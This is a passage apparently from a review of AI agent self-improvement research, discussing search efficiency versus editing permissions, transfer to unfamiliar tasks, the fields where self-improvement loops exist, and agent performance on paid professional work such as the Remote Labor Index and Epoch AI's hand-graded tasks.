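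With all seven operators editable, the simple method needed an average of 1,094 verifier calls, while the method that checks candidates against remembered failures needed 10.42. Both eventually found every possible target. Across 36,864 paired runs in four versions of the problem, the second method saved calls without changing which tasks could be solved. The call count leaves out the work of checking candidates against remembered failures, so the whole search was not necessarily 100 times faster.

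Changing the permissions, by contrast, made new targets possible. When only the four operators next to the inputs were editable, there were just 81 possible targets. Lu proves that no program under those permissions can reach one of the new targets, however good the search. Such proofs are rarely available for LLM agents, and a benchmark score doesn't distinguish better search from broader permissions. Most of the changes in *Self-Harness* probably improve the search, since instructions to create files early or stop repeating commands don't permit anything new.

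### Transfer to new tasks

Improvement carries over most easily when the new tasks resemble the practice tasks. GRADUS's large gains came when practice used the test's own tools and policies, and the gains in *Endless Terminals* almost disappeared on human-written tasks. More encouragingly, the gains in Self-play SWE-RL carried over to a new kind of instruction.

AIDE² provides one of the better tests of broader transfer. Three of its four outside benchmarks involve machine learning or difficult optimisation problems, like the tasks that guided the loop. The fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, asks agents to improve a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem absent from the loop. Both tested versions of the improved agent found similar changes to the model's calculations in all three attempts. The original agent and a version that engineers had developed over two years each found a comparable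 solution at most once. This evidence comes from only one task with three attempts per agent, and the task still has a numerical score to optimise.

Most real work has no such score. Tan and colleagues counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields and classified each field by how people check its work. Fifty-three of the loops were in fields where tests, simulations or attempts to reproduce a result can check the work. Law had one narrow loop, while economics, clinical decisions, history and philosophy had none, although models did well on examinations in these subjects. Good examination results are apparently not enough to build a loop when success depends on expert judgement.

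Researchers also sometimes present their systems as broader in scope than the tasks used to evaluate them. They did so for 55% of the 22 self-described recursive systems in the human-checked part of Chen, Zhu and Zheng's review.

### Results on paid and professional work

Agents have nevertheless improved quickly on work that people pay for. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%. In its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

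In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model fully met the standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On average, Fable 5.2 got 82% of the way to the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two models are nearly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, so their benchmark results did not predict this gap.

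The two studies use different tasks and standards, so their results don't contradict each other. On Epoch AI's tasks, models also tended to rely on their first attempts, reuse existing ideas and prefer their own output to better human work. These weaknesses matter for self-improvement because a model that prefers its own output would be a poor judge of its own practice, and one that reuses ideas may have trouble writing varied tasks.

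Neither the Remote Labor Index nor Epoch AI's test shows how much of the progress came from self-improvement. Besides practicing on its own attempts, a new model may have more training data, better human-designed environments, demonstrations from other models and a better harness. To separate these effects, a developer would have to train copies of one starting model with the same budget, let only one choose its own practice tasks, and compare them on the same paid projects.
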